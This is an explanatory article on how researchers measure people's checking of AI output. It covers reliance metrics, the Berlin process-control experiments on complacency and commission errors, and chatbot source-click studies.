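# Measuring how people check AI output

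## What counts as checking AI output and how it is recorded

Checking, or verification, is anything a person does to find out whether an AI output or proposed action is right before using or allowing it. A reader may open the source behind a chatbot's claim. A programmer may run suggested code before keeping it, or read a command before letting an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) run it. Many plans for using AI safely depend on checking. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe the central promise of a "human-in-the-loop" as the ability to override an AI system's wrong recommendations, but observe that people often cannot tell which ones are wrong. Much of checking happens in a person's head, so researchers study it through the traces it leaves.

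In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, with help from a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking and defend it with plausible reasons. One participant, P1014, asked for the ranking, disagreed with it and went back to the chatbot. P1014 reported having "discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

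A browser extension logged participants' typing, clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting and switches to another tab. The researchers found that nine people, such as P1014, paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. The submitted rankings also showed where participants had kept the chatbot's order and where they had rejected it.

P1014 checked the answer by asking follow-up questions, but the check failed because the questions went to the same chatbot that had made the error. The researchers suggest that people in this group sensed a problem but didn't consult anything outside the chat. If researchers scored only the final ranking, P1014 would appear to have accepted a wrong answer, but if they counted only follow-up questions, P1014 would appear careful.

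### Trust, checking, reliance and outcome

Studies often blur four things that are separate in P1014's case. Trust is an attitude toward the system. Checking is an activity. Reliance is choosing to use an AI's output or follow its advice, and it is visible in behaviour. The outcome is the quality of the finished work or decision.

Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence also influence people, and they criticise studies that use the two words interchangeably. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people accepted.

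Whether people rely on AI output is weak evidence of how they checked it. If one programmer accepts a function after an hour of testing and another accepts the same function at a glance, a log of acceptances will record both the same way. Liu and colleagues criticize measures based only on results for failing to separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance." Skipping a check can still be reasonable when the check would take more effort than the likely error justifies.

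The outcome depends on all of this and on how accurate the AI was. If a system is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts everything unread will be right 95% of the time too. A good result is therefore weak evidence of good checking unless the researcher also knows what happened in the cases the AI got wrong.

A person can agree with an AI without relying on it. If a doctor concludes that a scan shows a tumour and then sees that the AI reached the same conclusion, the final decision matches the advice, but the doctor may not have relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person's first decision coincides with the advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases,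 but the paper's influence index never rose above 0.27. The index compares how closely the clinicians' decisions matched the AI's before and after they saw its advice, and zero would mean no change.

Many experiments deal with this by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's advice, then asking again. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, and that in much real work nobody forms an independent judgement before seeing the AI's advice. People who agree with an AI's conclusion may also scrutinise its reasoning less, according to earlier evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

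### What each measure captures

Six kinds of record account for most of what researchers know about checking. Each captures one thing directly and leaves something else to inference.

| Measure | What it records directly | What a researcher must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Source click rate: the share of AI answers for which a person opens at least one cited source | The person opened a cited page | That they read it and compared it with the answer |
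| Dwell time: how long a person's gaze, or an open page, stays on a given piece of content | Seconds of gaze, or seconds with the page open | Attention and understanding; for an open page, that anyone was looking at it |
| Edits | Which words or lines the person changed, and by how much | That a change fixed an error and was not a matter of taste; that the person inspected what they left alone |
| Detection of planted errors: known mistakes that researchers put into AI output | Whether the person flagged the mistake, or whether it survived in the finished work | That the person recognised it, and would catch naturally occurring errors as often |
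| Approval latency: the time between an agent's request for permission and the person's answer | Elapsed time | That the person spent the time reading the request |
| Self-report | What the person says they did | That the account matches the behaviour |

A missing log entry is as hard to interpret as a recorded one. A user who opens no source may have skipped the check, may already know the fact, or may have looked it up somewhere the log does not cover. Pauses are even harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues counted any stretch of more than three seconds without input as idleness, and they found two patterns of it with opposite meanings. Participants who scrolled through the task page at the start, pausing occasionally, tended to accept few of the chatbot's errors, and the researchers interpreted these pauses as careful reading. Participants who paused for a long time before typing to the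 chatbot during the quiz tended to accept many errors, and the researchers interpreted these pauses as hesitation. They relied on the surrounding actions and on what participants wrote afterwards, because the pauses alone could not distinguish careful reading from hesitation.

With planted errors, unlike the other measures, the researcher knows in advance which parts of the output are wrong. For one of their tasks, Liu and colleagues had the chatbot summarise a 700-word scientific article with 11 altered details, and scored each participant by the share of the 11 that remained in the submitted summary. Such scoring needs care, because a participant who wrote a shorter summary could score well without noticing any of the errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes that organisations also test their own staff with planted errors, much as they hold fire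 drills.

Self-report is the easiest record to collect and the only one that gives a person's reasons, but it can be too vague to show how much they checked. Another participant, P1090, pasted the article into the chatbot, gave the summary "a rough review" and found it basically consistent with the original, but kept many of the errors. This account doesn't show how many sentences, if any, the participant compared with the article. Liu and colleagues collected such accounts after each task and found that they were sometimes vague and focused more on feelings about the chatbot than on what people did. Asking people to talk while they work gives more detail, but being studied can change how they check, which researchers call reactivity.

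### Appropriate reliance, detection rate and false alarm rate

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines overreliance as following incorrect advice and underreliance as not following correct advice, and most of the field shares these definitions.

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs or harmful actions that a person catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs or harmless actions that a person wrongly rejects. If an AI system produces 70 right outputs and 30 wrong ones, and a user rejects 5 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, the detection rate is 33% (10 of 30) and the false alarm rate is 7% (5 of 70).

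Both rates are necessary. Someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and is no use to anybody.

The overall acceptance rate, by contrast, can be very misleading. If a system is right 70% of the time, a user who accepts 70 of the 100 outputs at random has an acceptance rate equal to the system's accuracy without having judged any of the outputs. On average, that user accepts 49 right outputs (70% of 70) and 21 wrong ones (70% of 30). The table compares this user with the one in the example and two extreme cases.

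| User | Right outputs accepted (of 70) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 30) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Outputs handled appropriately (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User in the example | 65 | 20 | 33% | 7% | 75 |
| Accepts 70 at random | 49 | 21 | 30% | 30% | 58 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Sorts perfectly | 70 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The random user catches 9 errors and the user in the example catches 10, so their detection rates are similar, but the random user raises 21 false alarms and the other user raises only 5. Anyone who rejects at random has, on average, equal detection and false alarm rates, so the gap between the two rates shows an ability to tell correct output from incorrect output.

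Schoeffer and colleagues show that people with the same acceptance rate can differ widely in accuracy. In their example, an AI gives recommendations on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right on seven, and a person follows seven of the recommendations. If the person follows the seven correct ones, all ten decisions are right. If the three recommendations the person overrides were all correct, only four decisions are right. Accuracies of 60% and 80% are also possible.

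The same arithmetic can mislead anyone testing a new design. Suppose the AI's accuracy is *a* and a person accepts a share *A* of its recommendations. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, they will be right on yes-or-no decisions in an average share *Aa* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *a*) of cases. With both at 0.7, that is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. Whenever the AI is right more than half the time, this share grows with *A*, so any change that makes people accept more recommendations will raise their accuracy, even if they have learned nothing about when the AI fails.

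*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. The AI was right on 75% of trials. Between the first and last of four conditions, the share of trials on which people correctly followed the AI rose from 50.8% to 58.0%, while the share on which they correctly overrode it fell from 10.9% to 8.9%. Correct decisions therefore rose from 61.7% to 66.9% of trials. People accepted about 68% of the right recommendations in the first condition and 77% in the last, but their acceptance of wrong ones also rose, from 56% to 64%. The paper concludes that the conditions changed how often people followed the AI, not how well they distinguished good advice from flawed advice. In both conditions, participants were correct less often than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

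A drop in overreliance can also make an intervention look successful when people are not relying on the advice more appropriately. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic questions and visual estimation tasks and tested three ways of curbing overreliance on a language model's advice. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

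### Which measures researchers use and recommend

Raees and Papangelis made the most detailed recent count. They screened 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported overreliance, and eight reported underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer after first disagreeing.

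About ten studies used a newer pair of measures that takes the person's first answer into account. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. The main advantage of the pair is that it excludes mere agreement. It also discards a good deal of data, and Campagner and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates are less precise. A more serious problem for studying checking is that the pair leaves out cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong, in which only a check would reveal the error.

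These studies define "overreliance" differently. The older definition includes people who start with a wrong answer, see the AI give the same wrong answer and keep it. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list in their appendix counts only people who abandon a correct answer. Two papers can therefore report different overreliance rates for the same behaviour.

Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers measure appropriate reliance separately from accuracy, agreement and switching, and that the field adopt standard definitions. They also doubt how far the existing results apply to real work. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

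A different objection is that most of these measures suit a system that gives one answer for a person to accept or reject. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the measures do not work well for language models, whose answers can be partly right and whose users take individual sentences and ideas over many turns of conversation. For drafts and code, they propose measuring how much the final version differs from what the AI wrote. For fluent, persuasive answers, they propose controlled studies that plant errors and track how people verify the answers. For information-seeking, they suggest logging source clicks and follow-up questions. They do not test whether these new measures work better.

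Such records of checking are almost absent from the older literature. The behavioural measures that Raees and Papangelis catalogue all describe what people decided or how the decision turned out, and none measures checking. They remark that researchers introduce methods to make people engage more closely with AI advice but barely measure whether people do. Liu and colleagues, whose extension logged much else, also leave for future work the time people spend scrutinising an answer and the delay before they accept it.

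## Process-control experiments that counted which readings operators checked

Researchers studying industrial automation recorded checking directly years before today's chatbots. In experiments published from 2006 on, Dietrich Manzey, Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology gave people an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated technical system. Before acting on a diagnosis, people could open the system's readings to confirm it. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis fully, so they could work out what share of them each person had checked.

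The experiments tested whether complacency causes commission errors, as many researchers assumed. Complacency is insufficient monitoring or checking of an automated system. A commission error, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, is a case of overreliance. It can result from automation bias, the tendency to let automatically generated advice replace a thorough look at the available information. Automation bias can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm. Testing whether complacency was the cause of commission errors required a record of what people had checked before they made the error.

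### A life-support system with hidden readings

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within set limits. The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. An alarm then comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis. The operator must choose a repair, which takes 60 seconds. If the repair is wrong, the alarm stays on and the operator must keep the system stable by hand until a correct repair is finished.

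The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each of these is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it appears for ten seconds. The log therefore records every reading the operator opens, which it could not do if the readings were always on the screen.

As side tasks, operators also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. These tasks matter because complacency arises when other work competes with the automated task for a person's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey.

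### How the researchers scored checking

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a score for how fully operators verify a diagnosis. Before the experiment, the researchers use the system's design to list the readings a person should check to verify each diagnosis. During the experiment, the software logs every reading the operator opens after the alarm and before ordering a repair. The score is the fraction of listed readings that the operator opened. An operator who opens three of four listed readings scores 0.75, and opening unlisted readings does not raise the score.

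The result depends on which readings the researchers count. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used two lists, one of all the "relevant" readings that could help in checking a diagnosis, and a shorter one of the "necessary" readings that were enough to show whether the diagnosis was correct. The simplest faults had two necessary readings, and faults of medium difficulty had three or four. The hardest had two readings plus two active interventions, because two different faults produced the same readings and the operator had to change something in the system to tell them apart.

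In their first experiment, operators opened a falling share of the relevant readings over three 40-minute blocks with the aid, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had learned which readings they could do without, and the researchers describe this as an improvement in how operators sampled information. A count of clicks alone would have shown only the decline, which looks like growing complacency.

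A fixed standard of this kind is rare in later studies of AI. Studies that report a source click rate, for example, count one opened page as a check but don't define how many pages would have been enough. The Berlin researchers could set a standard because they had built the whole task environment. AutoCAMS had a short list of possible faults (nine in the 2012 version), each with known symptoms, and operators had to click to see each piece of evidence. Researchers can rarely list every possible error in a chatbot's answer.

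### The 2008 experiment

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one from the analysis for ignoring the instructions. The students first learned to find and manage faults without help. All of them then practised with the aid, and the researchers told them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults.

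The main session lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid correctly diagnosed the first nine, the eleventh and the twelfth. It produced no output for the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Seventeen of the 23 students (74%) followed the false diagnosis. On the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, these students opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, while the six who later caught the error opened 89%. This is the best evidence in the series that a checking score can predict who will catch an error, because the researchers measured checking before the error occurred and on faults where careless and careful operators got the same result. However, the size of the gap is uncertain because one group had only six people.

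Students who had experienced missed alarms during practice looked at more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 clicks a minute against 14 for the others. Only 18% of them overlooked the first silent fault, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly and followed the false one just as often. In the 2006 experiment, which Bahner and colleagues describe, false diagnoses during practice made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms. Students who followed the false diagnosis in 2008 had also monitored the system between alarms about as much as those who caught it. Researchers may therefore learn little about how carefully a person does one kind of checking from a record of another kind.

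### Errors after complete checking

Incomplete checking accounted for about 80% of the commission errors in 2008. The other 20% or so came from students who had opened everything they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. This second group was much larger in the next experiments.

For the first experiment in the 2012 paper, the researchers randomly divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The second had an aid that diagnosed faults, the third had one that also listed actions to take, and the fourth had one that would also carry out those actions once the operator confirmed them. The researchers warned the students with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check it. The aid made no mistakes during practice, then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before giving one false diagnosis.

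Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the false diagnosis, and the type of aid made no significant difference. The fault was not unusually hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly. When the aid was right, students using it got nearly 100% of diagnoses right, compared with about 91% for those working alone. The students with an aid therefore had a detection rate of 57% and a false alarm rate close to zero, as defined earlier. Each of them saw only one false diagnosis, so the 57% is a group rate and doesn't measure how reliably any one student would catch errors.

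Of the 18 students who went wrong, 11 had opened every necessary reading. The checking score did not differ significantly between students who caught the error and those who missed it. Both groups spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

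Manzey and colleagues interpret this as a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people check a reading without taking it in. They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view. The students who caught the error probably spent extra time because they had noticed the contradiction, since the two groups had not differed earlier. If so, time per reading could not have identified in advance who would miss the error. The researchers thought it unlikely that some students saw the contradiction and dismissed it, because those who missed the error had spent no more time on the contradictory readings than on earlier ones, but they accepted that the data could not rule this out.

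### Three routes to a wrong diagnosis

Their second experiment asked people what they had seen. It involved 88 engineering students, all with the most automated aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had already reported the same data at a conference, so the two publications count as one experiment. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. By comparing the answers with the log, the researchers could separate three routes to a commission error:

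- *Incomplete checking.* The person did not open all the necessary readings.
- *Looking without taking in.* The person opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed.
- *Discounting.* The person opened all of them, could report the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway.

Eleven of the 88 students followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had checked incompletely, four had looked at the evidence without taking it in, and one had discounted it but could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened.

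| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Had checked incompletely | Had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, 2008 | 17 of 23 (74%) | About 80% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 7 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 (4 could not report it correctly, 1 could) |

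The distinction between the second and third routes is based on five people, and the researchers inferred what they had paid attention to from what they remembered. Three of the four who had "looked without seeing" reported that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The researchers believe these three barely registered the reading, but they may instead have registered it and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. A questionnaire given after the decision can't distinguish the two. Recording gaze would measure attention more directly than recording clicks, though Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which pilots looked straight at an indicator and still made the error it should have prevented.

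The error rates in the table vary too much to serve as an estimate of how often people follow wrong advice. The students came from similar backgrounds and did much the same task, yet the rate ranged from 12.5% to 74%. The rate fell in the last experiment partly because, by design, half of the students had already seen the aid fail. The rate among the other half was 20%, still less than half the rate in the first 2012 experiment. These students also had an extra day of practice, with a 45-minute test of their skills, which may have helped.

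### What made people check more or less

Students completed fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more effort. In the first 2012 experiment, they completed 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. The group with the most automated aid accounted for most of the shortfall on the hard faults. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions needed to distinguish one fault from another. This was also the only group that never had to repair faults by hand, and the researchers suggest that the habit of leaving actions to the aid had spread to checking.

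The second experiment tested whether experiencing a failure makes people more careful. Half of the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%.

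Manzey and colleagues conclude that direct experience of failure may be an effective countermeasure. The overall difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the groups with only five correct diagnoses in between, where the count was six errors to none. After 20 correct diagnoses, it was three to two. The researchers compared checking in the 20-diagnosis groups, so the students who checked more were not clearly better at catching the error. The 2010 review was more pessimistic, stating that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Instructions alone did fail in this experiment, since every student had been told to cross-check the aid.

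Students who saw the early failure rated the aid as much less trustworthy afterwards. Their ratings slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they did not check less as their trust returned. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have expected these students to become less careful over the session.

Students' response times also did not track how many readings they checked. In the first experiment, the group with the most automated aid responded faster than the group that received only a diagnosis, although both completed about the same share of the checks on all but the hardest faults. In the second, students who opened more of the necessary readings did not take significantly longer to respond.

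### How far the method transfers to AI text

A language model's answer usually has no fixed list of checks that every reader needs to make. Suppose a chatbot writes a page about a medicine that contains a dozen factual claims. A researcher could list the claims and find a source for each, but a reader who already knows half of them doesn't need to look those up, and another reader might check several at once with a single good reference. A wrong dose also matters more than a wrong approval date, so a score that counts them equally would give too much credit for checking minor facts. If the page leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug, none of its claims would prompt the reader to check for it.

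The operators in Berlin had also spent hours learning which readings belonged to which fault, so a low score meant that they had left out a check they knew how to do. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has to work out what would count as a check, so they may check badly out of ignorance rather than complacency. Practice may also help chatbot users less. The operators became more efficient because the same kinds of fault kept coming back, whereas a chatbot user's next question may be on a different subject.

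Researchers can use a partial version of the method when they control the errors. For each planted error, they can decide in advance which passage or test would expose it, then record whether the person read that passage or ran that test. The summary task that Liu and colleagues used would suit this, because each of its 11 altered details contradicts an identifiable part of the original article, which gives 11 necessary comparisons. Their log of scrolling and clicks could not show which comparisons a participant made, because the whole article was available to read. To obtain a score like the one in Berlin, researchers would have to hide the article's passages behind clicks. That would make each check more work, and the Berlin operators completed fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more work. The score would also cover only the planted errors, not whether the participant had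 checked the rest of the summary sensibly.

Checking code is closer to the process-control experiments when a precise specification exists, because a programmer can use the specification to write tests that a function must pass. The same is true of routine paperwork, such as matching an AI-prepared invoice against an order and a delivery note. In such work, an organisation could list the necessary checks and log them.

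People can open the right evidence and still miss what it shows, and this is the finding that transfers most easily to checking AI output. In the two 2012 Berlin experiments, 16 of the 29 commission errors came after a complete check. The conditions should have made this unlikely, because the operators had trained on the task, the researchers had warned them, and the decisive evidence was a handful of readings that plainly contradicted the diagnosis. A web page that a chatbot cites may run to thousands of words, with the relevant sentence anywhere in it, so a click on the link is weaker evidence of a successful check than a click on a flow meter was.

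## Source clicks in experiments with chatbot answers

Many chatbots list web pages to support their answers, and software can log when a person opens one. Like the log in the Berlin experiments, this record shows which evidence people opened before deciding. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that logged these clicks for 308 adults in the United States. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance, which left little room to change either after seeing the results.

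### Hard questions with right and wrong answers

Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response that the researchers had written beforehand but presented as the output of "Theta", a prototype AI system. Four responses gave the right answer and four gave the wrong one. In each set of four, one response contained the answer alone, one added an explanation, one added three links to sources, and one added both. Participants never learned how often Theta was right. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web on their own.

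The questions came from two National Geographic books of odd facts for children. The researchers tried 32 of them on a separate group of 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. They produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer, or the wrong one, was correct. The links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, and led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate.

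Each question had only two answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong response chose the right answer. The detection and false alarm rates below follow from how often participants agreed with Theta.

| What the response contained | Detection rate (wrong responses rejected) | False alarm rate (right responses rejected) | Opened a source when Theta was wrong | Opened a source when Theta was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
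| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% | no links | no links |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | no links | no links |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 22.1% | 25.0% |

Adding links to a bare answer cut agreement with Theta's wrong responses from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with its right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Even with links, only 31.8% of final answers were correct when Theta was wrong, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong.

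Without links, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which most people's first guess is wrong. With links, participants rejected wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, by 5 percentage points for answers without an explanation and 3 points for answers with one.

Participants opened sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. Ideally, a person with limited time would open sources mainly for the wrong answers, but the click rates don't suggest that these participants could tell which answers were wrong.

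### How clicking related to accuracy, confidence and time

Participants opened at least one source for 318 of the 1,232 responses that had links, or 25.8%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 (15%) opened at least one for every response that had links. Those 45 people accounted for 180 of the 318 responses for which a source was opened.

| | Opened a source | Had links but opened none | Had no links |
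|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct when Theta was wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% | 19.5% |
| Final answer correct when Theta was right | 81.7% | 74.8% | 72.7% |

Across responses with links, participants were correct 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% of the time when they did not. When they opened one, they also took about twice as long (2.11 minutes against 1.08) and rated Theta's justification lower (4.58 against 5.08 on a seven-point scale). The researchers also planned to compare confidence, but they report no difference between opening a source and not opening one. Adding links to a bare answer raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 for right answers and from 4.92 to 5.43 for wrong ones, although participants left most of those links unopened.

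When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. In some cases the pages may not have settled the question, because the researchers had picked three links at random from the five to ten that Perplexity returned. One wrong response stated that the Moon had received more human visitors than the deepest part of the Mariana Trench. Two of its three links led to pages about the people who walked on the Moon, which would not show how many had reached the trench. The answer key is also debatable in places. It marks as true the claim that human eyes have more than a million moving parts, yet the supporting explanation includes the caveat that a component "may not be a moving part per se." A participant who read a page on the anatomy of the eye and answered "no" would have counted as deceived.

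These comparisons do not show that opening a source made people more accurate. The researchers randomized which responses had links, but participants chose whether to open them. The 45 people who always did so may be careful readers who would have been more accurate than others even without links. Other participants may have opened a source because the answer already looked doubtful, and the doubt alone could have led them to reject it. The lower ratings of Theta's justification fit that explanation, though Kim and colleagues note that the ratings may instead have dropped after people read the sources. A question's difficulty could also affect both clicking and accuracy. The paper's main analysis adjusts for differences between people and between questions, but its analysis of clicking compares unadjusted averages.

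Because links were assigned at random, the experiment supports firmer conclusions about the effect of showing links than about the effect of opening them. When Theta was wrong, showing links raised the share of correct final answers from 19.5% to about 27%, a gain of about 8 points. Participants opened a source for a quarter of those responses. If links help only when someone opens them, opening one must have raised accuracy by about 32 points (8 divided by 0.25). However, participants who left the links unopened also did slightly better than those who had none, with 24.2% correct against 19.5%. If those who opened sources and those who did not would have done equally well without links, opening a source added about 18 points (37.0% correct against 19.5%) and unopened links added about 5. The experiment cannot establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

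### Checking when the answer displays its own uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, let participants check a language model's answers using both source links and a Google search panel built into the page. The 192 participants, nearly all with university degrees and none in medical jobs, answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. For each question, they saw a prepared answer from the model, which was right for four questions and wrong for four. The software logged link clicks and searches.

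The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions of the page. The first showed no uncertainty. The second gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the third shaded individual words according to the model's uncertainty when generating them. The fourth showed a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score generated by the model itself.

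People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step did less outside checking than people who saw none. They opened links for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 64.6% compared with 65.7%, and no version of the page differed significantly from the others in accuracy. Both groups accepted about 52% of the wrong answers and 82% or 83% of the right ones.

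The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports a rate of 31.8% overall, but a separate analysis of the same group gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones. The search figures are more consistent and may explain why accuracy held up. People who saw the step-by-step scores searched for 33.9% of the wrong answers but only 15.7% of the right ones, while people who saw no uncertainty display did not check right and wrong answers at significantly different rates. The drop in searches therefore seems to have come mostly from right answers, which had no errors to find.

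Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this less favourably, suggesting that participants treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence and so relied on the model to report its own weaknesses. Some comments support this interpretation, including one from a participant who saw the diagram and did not verify anything because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information." Such reliance would be risky with a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence, and the researchers note that language models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident. The data are compatible with both interpretations, and a count of clicks and searches would not distinguish them.

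More checking did not guarantee correct answers either. One participant reported verifying carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right, the same score they would have got by accepting every answer.

Without an uncertainty display, people in this experiment opened links about twice as often as those in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The topic may explain some of the difference, since people may take more care over medicine than over trivia. The page itself may explain more, because it displayed the search panel prominently and asked participants after every question whether they had based their answer on the AI, its links or their own search. The click rate from one experiment describes people using a particular page for a particular task, so it is a poor guide to how often people check in general.

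### Hovering over a link without opening it

People can often learn what a source is without clicking by hovering, or resting the mouse pointer on the link, which may show the page's address, its title or a short extract, depending on the chatbot. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded hovers and clicks separately on nine chatbots, seven of which supported hovering. Both rates were below 25% on every chatbot, and people hovered more often than they clicked. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks.

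Only 12 undergraduates took part. In a group that small, one or two people who open every source could account for the difference between chatbots, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that such people are not rare. The 12 students were also asked to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, although the instructions did not mention the references. Most chatbot users have no such instructions, so these rates may overstate ordinary checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people "very rarely" open the sources cited in Google's AI summaries.

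The rates are also hard to interpret because the paper's account of the study does not specify what they are shares of. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. Someone who opened one reference in every answer would have a click rate of 100% if the rate was the share of answers with a click, but about 11% if it was the share of references clicked, so the same behaviour could look very diligent or negligent.

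Other researchers have counted hovering over a citation as a check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some participants received answers with one or five numbered citations, and could see a page's address by resting the pointer on its number. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), though 42% of them did it at least once. They were more likely to check answers with five citations than answers with one.

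For some participants, the citations were random addresses taken from answers to other people's questions. A glance at an address could be enough to see that it didn't fit the question, and a log of clicks would not have recorded that check. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When they had looked at the random addresses, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations.

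### What a source click does and does not show

A click shows that a person opened a page. A researcher who uses the click rate to measure checking must assume that people check answers by clicking and that every click is a check, but both assumptions often fail.

Kim and colleagues displayed their sources as full web addresses, which sometimes contained the answer. The response that denied that eyes have more than a million moving parts included a link with the words "over 2 million working parts" in its address, so a participant could have spotted the contradiction without opening it. This may partly explain why people did slightly better when they had links but didn't open them. Similarly, in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), which compared a chatbot with ordinary search, many participants didn't click on any search results. One explained that the extracts on the results page already showed what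 most of the websites said.

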